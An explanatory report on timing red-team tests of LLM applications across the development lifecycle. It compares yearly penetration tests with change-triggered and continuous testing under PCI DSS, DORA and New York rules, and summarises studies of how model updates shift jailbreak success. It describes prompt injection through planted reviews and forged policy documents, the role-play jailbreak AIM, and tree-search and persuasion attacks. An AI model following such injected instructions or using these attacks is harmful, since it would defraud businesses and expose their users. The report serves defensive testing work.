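# When and how often to red-team LLM applications across the software development lifecycle

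## What does it mean to time red-teaming by the development lifecycle?

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with its owner's consent, to find harmful or insecure behaviour before others do. The practice comes from cybersecurity, where a red team tries to break into an organisation's systems as an intruder would. Companies now also red-team the software they build around large language models (LLMs), the AI models that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, and testers look for a wider range of problems as a result. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, covers toxic or biased answers and invented facts as well as break-ins.

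Timing red-teaming by the development lifecycle means testing an application at set points during development and again whenever it changes. A growing body of advice favours this over the habit, from older security work, of booking a test for a fixed date, often once a year. Whether the advice is good depends a great deal on what an LLM application consists of and who can alter it.

### The parts of an LLM application

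An LLM application is software built around a large language model. The model only produces text, and the developer's code around it does everything else, such as looking up an order or sending an email.

For example, a customer might tell the support assistant on a retailer's website that a pair of headphones arrived broken and ask for a refund. The application first runs the message through a filter that looks for abuse and known attack phrases. It then searches the retailer's policy documents for passages on returns, a step developers call retrieval. Next, it assembles one long input that starts with the system prompt, which contains the retailer's standing instructions to the model: be polite, discuss only orders and products, and never refund more than the customer paid. The policy passages come next, followed by the customer's message. The application sends this input to a model that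 another company runs. The model returns either an answer for the customer or a formatted request to use the refund tool, which is ordinary code that moves money. The application carries out any such request, and a second filter checks the final answer before it reaches the customer. Both filters are guardrails, a term for any rule or classifier that constrains what goes into or comes out of the model.

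This arrangement is vulnerable because instructions, documents and customer messages all reach the model as one stretch of text. An attacker can therefore write something that the model follows as if the retailer had written it, which security researchers call prompt injection. The attacker does not have to be the person in the chat. OWASP describes an attacker who posts a product review containing a phishing link. The application later retrieves the review, and the model repeats the link to someone else in a summary. A jailbreak, by contrast, is input that gets the model to produce what its safeguards should refuse, such as instructions for a crime.

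Control over the parts is scattered, even in a small application like this one:

| Part | In the retailer's assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A hosted model that the application calls over the internet | The supplier; the retailer chooses which version to call |
| System prompt | Standing instructions on tone, topics and refunds | The retailer's developers |
| Retrieved documents | The policy library | Customer-service and legal staff, often without a software release |
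| Tools | The refund tool | The retailer's payments team |
| Guardrails | Filters on messages and answers | The retailer's developers, and the supplier for any filter inside the hosted service |

The top row matters most for timing. A company can develop its own language model, but the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) notes that companies commonly use one from an outside organisation. If the company embeds that model in its own system, the model stays the same until the company replaces it. The company may instead use an application programming interface (API) to call a model that the supplier runs. The retailer does this, so it answers to its customers for a product that depends on a model it did not build, cannot inspect and does not run.

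A retailer would be mistaken to rely on its model supplier's red-teaming, because the supplier has never seen the refund tool or the policy library. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that firms that build applications often run their own tests, whatever the model's developer has already done, because the likely harms depend on their own users and platform. Ofcom adds that such testing matters more where the developer does not share its full results. For example, researchers at the 2024 Black Hat security conference presented attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants. According to OWASP, these attacks mostly exploited loose search permissions around the model rather than the model itself, so no test of the model alone would have found them.

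### Red-teaming and its neighbours

Four kinds of assessment come up constantly in arguments about timing, and people often run them together.

Red-teaming means attacking the application, manually, with automated tools or both, and adjusting the attacks based on how it responds. If the retailer's assistant refuses a false refund claim, the tester might next paste in a forged policy paragraph that appears to allow the refund. Testers often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. For example, 10 improper refunds in 200 attempts is a rate of 5%.

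A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attack that looks for exploitable security flaws. According to Sauter's *OWASP Red Teaming*, an article for the testing company Promptfoo, third parties usually perform penetration tests for an audit, while internal staff usually do the red-teaming. This distinction isn't sharp, since outside firms can also red-team. A more reliable difference is what counts as a result. Older security exercises aim at definite events, such as the theft of an administrator's password. An attack on a language model may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so the tester has to judge its success rate against a threshold.

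A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that testers give to every model in the same form so that they can compare the scores. Ofcom's example is a trial version that the ML Commons working group released in April 2024, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Because the prompts aren't tailored to a particular application, the retailer's hosted model could score highly even though the benchmark never tested the refund tool. Red-teaming exercises can be tailored to each system, but this makes their results hard to compare.

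Monitoring means observing the live application through logs, alerts, user complaints and spot checks of its answers. It shows what real users and attackers have already done, whereas a red team supplies the attacks itself. OWASP wants the red team to check production monitoring but does not make monitoring the team's job. If a simulated prompt injection sets off no alert, the red team reports the missing alert as a finding.

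These distinctions affect how often a team can test. Some automated red-teaming tools replay a stored list of prompts. This can run every night, but by Ofcom's definitions it is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming. People who invent new attacks take much longer. Ofcom learned that exercises by Google's AI red team typically last between one and a half and three months. A request to "red-team after every change" can therefore be modest if it means replaying stored prompts, but unrealistic if it means having people invent new attacks.

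### Stages and schedules

The development lifecycle is the course of a piece of software from idea to daily use. This report divides it into four stages. In design, the retailer decides what the assistant may do, which model it will use and whether it should handle refunds at all. There is nothing to attack yet, but the team can already ask how someone might abuse the plan. In development, programmers have a working version in a test environment and change it daily. In pre-release, the candidate is complete and someone must decide whether to release it to customers. In operation, customers use the assistant while the retailer and its supplier keep changing it. Development therefore continues during operation, since a new tool or a rewritten system prompt goes through its own small round of design, development and release.

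Within this course there are three ways to schedule a test.

**Testing by date** means the retailer tests at a fixed interval, say every March. This is easy to budget for and to show an auditor, and it leaves time to hire good testers. But the test dates don't depend on when the software changes. Suppose the payments team raises the assistant's limit on automatic refunds from £50 to £500 in April. For the next eleven months, the retailer's only test report will describe the assistant with the £50 limit.

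Red-teaming **by change** means testing when the application is altered. Sauter suggests a run whenever developers edit the prompt file, add a source to retrieval or deploy a new model. These runs fit naturally in the delivery pipeline (CI/CD), the automated steps that build, test and release software. But a change has to be recorded to trigger a test, so none starts if the legal department edits the policy library outside the pipeline or the supplier adjusts the hosted model without notice.

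**Continuous** testing runs automated attacks against the application without pause or at short intervals, whether or not anything has changed. Sauter mentions intervals of 12 hours, 24 hours and a week; OWASP recommends assessment "ideally weekly or even more often". A nightly run is, strictly speaking, also a test by date, but it leaves changes untested for less time. If changes fall at random between tests, a change waits on average half the interval to be tested, which is six months under a yearly schedule, three and a half days under a weekly one and twelve hours under a daily one. Such frequent testing is less thorough, because only automated attacks can keep up the pace.

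A company can combine all three, and most of the advice assumes it will. The dispute is over which one should mainly determine when to red-team.

### The claim

An application's configuration is the whole set of its parts at a given moment: the model version, system prompt, documents, tools and their permissions, and guardrails. The case for testing by change rests on the observation that a tester always attacks a particular configuration.

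*A red-team result describes one configuration of an application. When the configuration changes, the result may no longer hold, so new tests should follow changes of configuration and not mainly the calendar.*

Let *S*(*A*, *c*) be the success rate of a set of attacks *A* against a configuration *c*. The retailer measured *S*(*A*, *c*₁) in March, but its customers have been using *c*₂ since April. If the retailer still relies on the March report, it is assuming without checking that *S*(*A*, *c*₂) is about equal to *S*(*A*, *c*₁).

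The assumption will often be true, as when someone corrects a misspelt street name in the policy library and nothing else changes. The claim requires only that some harmless-looking changes are dangerous and that developers cannot reliably identify them beforehand. If they could, they would need to test only after the dangerous changes.

Sauter argues that any change could have unexpected consequences because generative AI is nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. This confuses randomness with sensitivity. Randomness makes a success rate harder to measure, but the rate can still be stable, just as a die's odds are the same on every throw. Sauter's claim requires sensitivity, meaning that small edits tend to shift the rate itself. OWASP gives a more relevant example from an unnamed master's thesis, in which adding retrieval to an application made its answers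 more factual but less emotionally intelligent, although the underlying model stayed the same. However, this is a single case and concerns the quality of answers, not their security, so the claim needs better support.

The success rate also depends on *A*, not just on *c*. If attackers invent a better method, the retailer's assistant becomes less safe even if nobody has changed it. A schedule that responds only to changes in the application will miss this, however sensitive it is to those changes. This is why the claim says "not mainly the calendar", which still leaves room for some tests on fixed dates.

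### Who gives the advice, and who profits from it

The idea that testing should recur is older than any of the documents quoted here, but OWASP's January 2025 guide turned it into explicit instructions for LLM applications. OWASP wrote that "red teaming is not a one-time event" and told developers to begin it early in design, continue it through all stages and build automated LLM tests into their delivery pipelines. In October 2026, OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which sets out an eight-phase method from planning to remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), describing the manual when the draft was open for comment, wrote that the last phase includes adding successful attacks to the pipeline as regression tests, which run again after later changes to check whether an old weakness has returned.

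NeuralTrust, a security company that sells protection and risk detection for AI systems, helped write the manual and sponsors the OWASP project. The manual's appendix features one of NeuralTrust's own jailbreak techniques. Such commercial ties are typical of the field. When OWASP (2026) announced new sponsors in March, it named several other security firms and listed five former sponsors that larger companies had bought, including Lakera, Prompt Security and SPLX. OWASP presented these purchases as a sign of its frameworks' part in "shaping the AI security market". SPLX also appears in the 2025 guide's list of tools, with a product for "automated and continuous" red-teaming. Sauter's article explains OWASP's advice and shows at nearly every step how to follow it with Promptfoo's software.

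OWASP states that its project is neutral between vendors and that sponsors get no special say in its governance. Even if this is true, vendors of continuous testing all have an interest in companies buying more testing, so neutrality between them does not make the project neutral on that question. Firms that depend on yearly penetration tests have the opposite interest.

Some of the organizations that give similar advice have nothing to sell. The Japan AI Safety Institute, a public body, recommends a first exercise before release and further ones after events such as a change to the system prompt, the model's parameters or the security measures. Ofcom concluded that evaluators will have to keep updating their methods as attacks evolve. This agreement makes it less likely that the whole idea is a sales pitch, but advisers read one another's work and may not have reached the same view independently.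 Stronger evidence would come from running the same attacks against the same application before and after a change, with enough repetitions to distinguish a real shift from chance.

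## Does a yearly penetration test suit an LLM application?

People usually contrast continuous testing with a penetration test that an outside firm performs in the same month every year, regardless of how the software has changed. Several rules require a test at least once a year, but the payment-card industry's rule has long required another after any significant change. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which changes count as significant.

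### Where the yearly interval comes from

NIST, the US government's standards institute, wrote in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) that penetration testing once a year "may be sufficient" because of its "high cost and potential impact". The tests need a lot of skilled labour, and they can damage live systems because the testers use real attacks. NIST advised organisations to run less laborious tests in between, such as automated scans for known flaws. It added that US federal law already required some security testing at least yearly, and that organisations might want to test more often because an assessment only shows security at one point in time.

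The yearly interval was therefore a compromise between thoroughness, price and danger, and NIST did not base it on how quickly new flaws appear. NIST's reasons apply less to some tests of an LLM application. A script can send thousands of prompts to a copy of the retailer's assistant whose refund tool moves no real money, which costs far less than hiring experts and puts no customer at risk. The reasons still apply when skilled people attack the live system.

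Other bodies have made testing intervals compulsory. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, covers companies that handle payment cards. Its version 4.0.1 was open for comments until July 2026, according to Malone (2026), in *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*. New York's Department of Financial Services, or DFS (2023), sets cybersecurity rules for the financial firms it supervises. The European Union does the same through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). These texts differ more than the phrase "annual penetration test" suggests:

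| Source | Regular testing | Testing after a change |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (guidance) | A yearly penetration test may be enough, with lighter tests in between | Suggests that a test might wait until a planned major upgrade is complete |
| PCI Security Standards Council | Penetration test at least every 12 months | New penetration test after any significant upgrade or change |
| DFS | Penetration test at least yearly | Automated scans promptly after any material change, with manual review of systems that the scans do not cover |
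| European Union | "Appropriate tests" of critical systems at least yearly; threat-led penetration tests at least every three years for selected firms | Vulnerability assessment before every deployment, for two kinds of institution only |

A threat-led penetration test imitates the methods of real attackers against a firm's live systems. DORA requires it only of firms that the authorities select, partly for their importance to the financial system. For the yearly tests, DORA lets firms choose what is appropriate, and its examples range from penetration tests to source-code reviews and questionnaires. A European bank could therefore, in principle, meet its yearly duty without a penetration test.

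New York's regulators have reversed themselves twice on whether continuous monitoring can replace a yearly penetration test. Law Journal Newsletters (2016) reported that they first proposed compulsory yearly tests, then revised the draft to accept "continuous monitoring" instead. The 2023 amendment deleted that alternative, and the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Section 500.5* now requires a penetration test at least annually. The amendment did not discourage firms from testing more often. The old rule defined continuous monitoring as systems that detect changes which may create or indicate vulnerabilities, and a firm could have such systems without ever attacking itself.

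### What the rules require after a change

PCI DSS comes closest to what advocates of testing after changes want. GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing* quotes the previous major version, from 2018, which already required a test every year and after any significant upgrade or modification, such as an operating-system upgrade or a new web server. Under the current text, testers must also repeat the penetration test after a repair to verify that it worked.

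The standard sets a shorter interval where systems tend to change more often. Many companies use segmentation, which separates the systems that hold card data from the rest of the network. An ordinary merchant must test this separation at least every 12 months, but a service provider must test it at least every six. The PCI Security Standards Council explains that service providers tend to have larger networks that change more often, so the separation is more likely to fail. By the same reasoning, an LLM application that is edited frequently would need testing more often than a stable one.

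Another part of PCI DSS deals with a problem similar to that of the hosted model. A payment page often loads scripts from several sources, and the merchant may not notice when one of them changes. The standard requires merchants to compare the page that customers receive with a known earlier version, at least weekly or at an interval they have justified through a risk analysis. Although this check is a comparison rather than an attack, it shows that an industry known for yearly tests already accepts weekly automated checks where someone else can alter the product.

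New York's rule is weaker on this point because a material change triggers scans but no new penetration test. According to NIST, a vulnerability scanner identifies machines, open network ports and known vulnerabilities. It would not detect that the retailer's assistant now treats forged policy documents as genuine. The rule does require a manual review of any system that scans do not cover, and a careful firm might conclude that this includes its LLM application, but the rule does not explicitly require the reviewer to attack it.

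DORA requires central securities depositories, which keep records of securities, and central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers, to assess vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy any application. DORA's testing articles don't set this condition for other firms. *Digital operational resilience testing*, a page that Austria's financial regulator (the FMA) describes as non-binding, nonetheless includes larger changes, incidents and upgrades among the events that should lead to a test.

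### Which changes count as significant?

A retailer that follows PCI DSS must test every year and also decide after each change whether a new test is due. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?* lists changes that a company must at least consider, including new software, major upgrades, changes in the flow of card data, and changes to outside suppliers or the services they provide. The company then judges whether a listed change is significant for its own systems.

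Suppose the retailer's refund tool falls within the scope of PCI DSS. Moving the assistant to a new hosted model plausibly counts as a change on the list, either as a major software upgrade or as a change in a supplier's service. Last April's rise in the refund limit from £50 to £500 is harder to classify, because the software and card data flows stayed the same but a successful attack now costs ten times as much. Editing one sentence of the system prompt doesn't resemble any change on the list.

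A company also has reasons to decide that a change is not significant. Hagdahl (2020), in *Guidance to Remain PCI Compliant After Making Changes to Your IT Infrastructure*, wrote that missing follow-up after a significant change was one of the most avoidable failures that assessors saw "time and again". Companies would alter their systems, then tell the assessor months later that the change had not been significant. Synack's *PCI DSS Penetration Testing Requirements* similarly criticizes companies that test only on a yearly schedule, and calls the yearly interval "a floor, not a target". Synack sells penetration tests and would gain from more of them, but its reading matches the standard's wording, "at least once every 12 months".

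Cost explains some of the reluctance. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* puts the price of AI red-teaming between $25,000 for basic automated testing and $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system. Suppose the retailer edits its system prompt every week and changes its model four times a year. Buying a new engagement after each of those 56 changes would cost between $1.4 million and $11.2 million a year. Few retailers would spend that on a refund assistant, so if the rule treated every edit as significant, companies would probably ignore it.

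The assessment firm Schellman says in *What is a Significant Change Within an Environment?* that companies can limit a retest to the change and its impact. This works well when someone replaces a time server with another of the same model, because an engineer can list the systems that depend on it. It is harder to limit a retest after a change to a system prompt, because the model reads the whole prompt before every answer. A new sentence about delivery times could conceivably affect how the assistant handles refunds, so the retailer may not know which behaviour to retest even though it can see exactly which words changed.

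This favours a cheap, broad test after small edits and a full penetration test after changes that clearly increase the harm the application could do, such as a new tool or a higher refund limit. PCI DSS already takes a similar approach to ordinary software, requiring automated scans as well as penetration tests after significant changes, but it does not include a scan that can detect bad behaviour in a language model.

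### The assumptions behind a yearly interval

A yearly interval is easiest to defend for software that changes little between tests. The retailer's assistant changes 56 times a year, so it spends about six and a half days in each configuration, and a yearly test examines one of about 56. The assistant would change again before a two-week test finished. The testers could attack a frozen copy instead, but NIST warns that differences between a test system and the live one can lead testers to miss vulnerabilities.

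However, the fraction 1 in 56 makes the yearly test look worse than it is. Successive configurations share nearly all their parts, so a flaw in the refund tool that was present in March will probably still be there in June. The fraction measures only the share of the year's software that the testers saw in its exact form. How much of what they learned has gone out of date depends instead on how far each edit shifts the assistant's behaviour. The assumption of few changes may hold well enough for a company that edits its prompt twice a year and keeps a pinned version of the model, which changes only when the company decides.

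Penetration testers also traditionally expect their findings to be repeatable. If a tester gets into a database through a badly written search box, the same input should work again. Attacks on a language model often succeed only some of the time, so testers have to report success rates. Forrester calls this an enormous shift from the older habit of "found it, fix it".

This breaks the assumption but is not by itself a reason to avoid yearly testing, because a yearly tester can repeat prompts as easily as a nightly script can. The greater danger comes when testers check a repair. Suppose an attack on the assistant succeeds in 10% of attempts, and the retailer's repair does nothing. A tester who tries the attack once more has a 90% chance of seeing it fail and may record the problem as solved. The tester would need 29 attempts to bring the chance of this mistake below 5%, if the attempts are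 independent. PCI DSS requires a repeat test after a repair but sets no number of attempts, which was reasonable for flaws that can be exploited either every time or never.

Whether repairs last depends on where the retailer makes them. If programmers add a line to the refund tool that rejects any refund larger than the purchase, the limit holds whatever the model writes, until someone edits that code. If they instead add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to refuse such refunds, the repair depends on how the model responds to the whole prompt. An edit elsewhere in the prompt next month, or a new model next quarter, could undo the repair even if that sentence stays the same. The assumption that repairs last therefore holds only for those made in ordinary code. A retailer that repairs flaws in code where it can will have less to retest.

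### How long does a flaw survive?

A rare but thorough test may find more than a frequent, shallow one. A simple calculation shows how frequency and thoroughness trade off.

Suppose tests take place every *T* days and each one finds a given flaw with probability *p*. If the flaw appears at a random moment, it waits *T*/2 days on average for the first test. The average number of tests needed to find it is 1/*p*, so it survives for another 1/*p* − 1 intervals after that first test. Its expected lifetime is

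*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) days.

Take a yearly penetration test that finds the flaw nine times out of ten, and a weekly automated run that finds it only three times out of ten:

| Schedule | Chance of finding the flaw per test | Average wait for the first test | Average extra time from misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.9 | 182.5 days | 40.6 days | 223 days |
| Weekly | 0.3 | 3.5 days | 16.3 days | 20 days |

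The weekly test, though weaker, does eleven times better than the yearly one. It would do as well as the yearly test with only about a 3% chance of finding the flaw in each run.

Most of the delay under the yearly schedule is time spent waiting for the next test, so an extra test after a risky change would help a great deal. With weekly testing, most of the delay comes from tests that miss the flaw. If the retailer edited its prompt weekly and ran the same tests immediately after each edit instead of on a fixed day, it would save only the three and a half days of waiting, so a company that already tests weekly gains more by improving its attacks than by changing when it runs them.

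Neither probability was measured, and the formula depends on some generous assumptions. The most important is that misses are independent, so a flaw that escapes one run has the same chance of being caught by the next. This is often false for a fixed list of prompts. If no prompt on the list involves a forged policy document, the suite will miss that flaw every time it runs. In the formula, *p* is then zero and the expected lifetime is infinite, however often the suite runs.

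Now suppose the weekly suite can find 70 of 100 flaws, each with the same 30% chance per run, but can never find the other 30. Used alone, it would remove the 70 in about 20 days on average and leave the 30 until a customer or an attacker found them. If the retailer added a yearly test that found each remaining flaw with probability 0.9, those flaws would last 223 days on average, and the average over all 100 would be about 81 days. That is much shorter than the average with the yearly test alone, and with the weekly suite alone there is no finite average.

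If the retailer hires the same firm every year and the firm uses the same methods, it may well miss the same flaws it missed the year before. The figure of 0.9 is also high for a test that lasts a couple of weeks. The PCI Security Standards Council says that a penetration test that finds nothing usually reflects shortcomings in the tester rather than strong security at the company.

The formula also counts only the days until someone finds the flaw, but the customer remains exposed until someone repairs it. If repairs take 90 days, the totals become 313 days for yearly testing and 110 for weekly, and the weekly schedule's advantage shrinks from elevenfold to less than threefold. If the retailer never repairs the flaw, frequent testing only adds to its list of known flaws. However, frequent edits may remove some flaws by accident before anyone finds them, so 223 days may overstate the exposure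 under yearly testing.

Researchers could replace these guesses with a direct comparison. They would plant known flaws in copies of one application, test the copies on different schedules at equal cost, and record how long each flaw lasted. The result would be better evidence about the right interval than NIST's remark on cost, which was not meant to answer that question.

### What an independent yearly test does better

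The strongest argument for keeping a yearly test is that human testers look in places that automated prompts don't cover. The PCI Security Standards Council calls penetration testing "a highly manual process" in which testers often chain weaknesses together, for example by taking over one server and using it to attack the next. A scan is only one of the first steps. Against the retailer's assistant, a tester might use prompt injection to learn the name of an internal system, then enter that system through an ordinary programming error. A suite that only checks the assistant's answers could record the leaked name as a minor fault without testing what an attacker could do with it.

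LLM applications also contain a lot of conventional software. The refund tool has to check who is asking, the policy library has access permissions, and the delivery pipeline holds passwords that could let an intruder alter the whole application. Forrester warns that companies often leave such parts untested because of the cost. One interviewee in its research advised readers to "replace the word 'AI' with any software" and assess the same controls. Forrester uses the article to promote a paid report, but the advice is sound. The assumptions behind a yearly interval hold much better for these parts than for the system prompt.

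Independence matters because developers who write both a prompt and its tests can overlook the same attack twice. PCI DSS allows a firm's own qualified employees to do the testing if they are organisationally independent of what they test. European Union rules for threat-led tests are stricter. A firm that uses its own staff must bring in external testers for every third test, and the largest banks may use only external testers. Changing testers also makes misses less correlated between tests, as the survival formula assumes.

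Formal tests can also include suppliers. When an outside technology service supports a critical function, DORA requires the financial firm's contract to commit the supplier to taking part in the firm's threat-led tests. A bank whose critical services relied on a hosted model would therefore have a contractual right to the model supplier's cooperation, which it doesn't get by running its own nightly prompts.

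Finally, customers and regulators want evidence from someone other than the developer. PCI DSS lets providers that host many customers on shared systems meet part of their obligations by supplying redacted penetration-test results. After a threat-led test, European authorities issue an attestation that other authorities can recognise, so a firm operating in several countries doesn't have to repeat the test for each one.

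Such an attestation confirms that the firm carried out the test according to the rules, but does not certify that the application is secure. A business customer who receives the retailer's March report in October should ask which model version, system prompt and tools the testers attacked, and what the retailer has changed since.

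## What happens to an application's safety when its model changes?

The exact model version isn't enough to fully predict how the retailer's assistant will respond to an attack. A hosted model can behave differently next month under the same name, and the retailer can alter its model without editing the application's code.

### Four kinds of model change

| Change | What happens | What the retailer knows in advance |
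|---|---|---|
| Chosen upgrade | The retailer switches to another model version | The date and both version names |
| Silent update | The supplier changes the model behind a name that stays the same | Often nothing |
| Serving fault | The supplier's machines or software run an unchanged model incorrectly | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning | The retailer trains the model further on its own examples | The date and the training data |

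Developers sometimes have to upgrade a model because suppliers retire old versions. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested five OpenAI models and noted that four were due for retirement in 2024. Pinning a version therefore protects against silent updates only until the supplier retires that version, and it doesn't protect against serving faults.

The application depends on the model to refuse harmful requests, resist prompt injection and write its output in the expected format. These behaviours come from training, not from rules that programmers write, so new training by the supplier or the retailer can shift all of them at once. For example, a model trained to follow instructions more closely might keep to the retailer's system prompt better but also be more likely to obey an instruction hidden in a product review.

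A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the supplier's serving software picks one. If a fault in that software sometimes discards the most likely word, the lost word could be the start of a refusal or a bracket that the refund tool needs. A missing bracket usually just breaks a feature, but format errors become a security problem if the application fails open. For example, a filter that blocks a message only when a model returns the single word "block" will let the message through if the model starts to return "Verdict: block".

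### What the first comparisons found

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same eight tasks. For one task, the models answered 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and their output went directly to the site's automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

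GPT-4 had not become worse at programming. The June version put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only, and these made the program invalid. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of an earlier and shorter version of the paper, objected that the code test did not check whether the code was correct. It argued that the results showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. That is fair about programming ability, but for an application that runs the model's output directly, the relevant success rate was the 10% measured before the extra text was removed. The critique also warns that drifting behaviour makes it hard to build reliable products on hosted models.

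The June version of GPT-4 was also harder to attack. Chen and colleagues collected 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly and labelled the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. The researchers then put each question inside AIM, a popular jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, and GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% to 31%. GPT-3.5's rate with the jailbreak fell only from 100% to 96%, and its rate on the plain questions rose from 2% to 8%. One jailbreak is weak evidence about attacks in general. Still, developers would have reached opposite conclusions about the new GPT-4 depending on whether they checked only the output format or only the jailbreak.

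Random variation does not seem to explain shifts of this size. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, whereas two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June. Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions, however, so their results are not direct evidence of silent updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), which proposes release checks for such updates, nonetheless cites the fall from 52% to 10% as a change without a new version. That change would have been silent only for developers who called GPT-4 by its undated name.

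An update can also appear to improve security more than it does. *Do Anything Now* (2023) describes tests of jailbreak prompts from online communities on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the major communities worked about equally well on the March and June versions but stopped working on the November one. The November version refused these prompts even when the question they contained was "what is the result of 1 + 1", and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. If so, the safeguard may have reacted to familiar wording, since three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

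Ma and colleagues tested five models on a task close to a guardrail's, labelling online comments and software discussions as toxic or non-toxic. They compared each model with every newer one, using each combination of four prompts and two datasets. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 comparisons, and 70.2% of those declines were greater than 5%. The 58.8% figure somewhat overstates how often a developer would see a decline, because each model appears in several pairs. Their published accuracies show a decline in 16 of the 32 comparisons between consecutive releases.

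The effect of a model update depended on the prompt. When GPT-3.5 moved from its March to its June version, accuracy on general comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two examples. So another company's good experience with an update is weak evidence of how the retailer's own prompt will perform. The new errors would also let more abuse through a filter. Among the software discussions, 90% of the answers that went from right to wrong concerned toxic discussions, although only 42.5% of the discussions were toxic.

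An update can introduce new failures even when it improves average performance. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) trained successive versions of open models such as Llama on the same tasks in the same way, then counted *negative flips*, the cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. On school mathematics problems, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy from 24.45% to 33.09%, but 8.49% of all problems flipped from right to wrong. On a multiple-choice language test, accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, while 10.27% of answers flipped from right to wrong, which implies that about 10.44% flipped from wrong to right.

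The same arithmetic applies to attacks. Using the earlier notation, where *S*(*A*, *c*) is the success rate of attacks *A* against configuration *c*,

*S*(*A*, *c*₂) − *S*(*A*, *c*₁) = share of attacks that newly succeed − share that newly fail.

Suppose 10 of the retailer's 200 stored attacks worked on the old model and 8 work on the new one. The success rate has fallen from 5% to 4%, but all 8 could be attacks that used to fail, and one of them might reach the refund tool. To find out, the retailer has to compare the results attack by attack. Echterhoff and colleagues did not test attacks, and some flips in a retailer's results would be due to chance, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

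### Are newer models harder to attack?

Newer models are often safer, but a newer version can also be easier to attack than the one before it. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within the same family. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The search found none for the most recent Claude and GPT models it covered, or for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

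Many separate attacks can still succeed against a model with no known universal jailbreak. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1) with 7,826 harmful requests, using two methods. In tree search, an attacking model rewrites each request in several ways and keeps rewriting the versions that get the most harmful replies. In persuasion, it rewrites the request once, for example as a question from a researcher. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

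| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success of persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success of both combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 resisted them less well than either. Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from how often it returned no answer. Under persuasion attacks, the gap remains even when unanswered attempts are excluded. Fable 5.1 did improve in one of the most serious categories, child safety, where the success rate of tree search fell from 10.17% to 5.49%.

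Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which makes the size of the decline uncertain. A stronger attacker would raise the success rate even if the target were no weaker. Yearly penetration tests have the same problem, since a worse result may only mean that the testers have better tools than they did the year before. Franco also tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a real application, which would probably have stopped some of the attacks.

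*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models with the same method, an algorithm that repeatedly mutated attack prompts and kept the most successful. The attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Every run against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than any run against Gemma 2 or 4, but three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. A second, larger judge model also confirmed only 74% of the harmful verdicts it reviewed. Gemma 3 was the first of the four to handle images, and Mitra suspects that this redesign disrupted earlier safety training but could not rule out other causes.

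Mitra then replayed the attacks from each generation against the others. Attacks developed on other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. A developer who moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and reran only stored attacks would have seen the success rate drop from 19.0% to below 7%, even though a fresh search for attacks on Gemma 3 reached 33.7%. Harmful requests sent without any attack were a better warning sign, because their success rate rose from 5.2% to 11.3%.

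Comparing only the oldest and newest Gemma models would suggest steady progress. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the security of model-written code. From their first to their newest versions, the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families appear to narrow the gap between working code and secure code, but the gap widened at a version in between, so a company that built its product on that version would have faced a wider gap.

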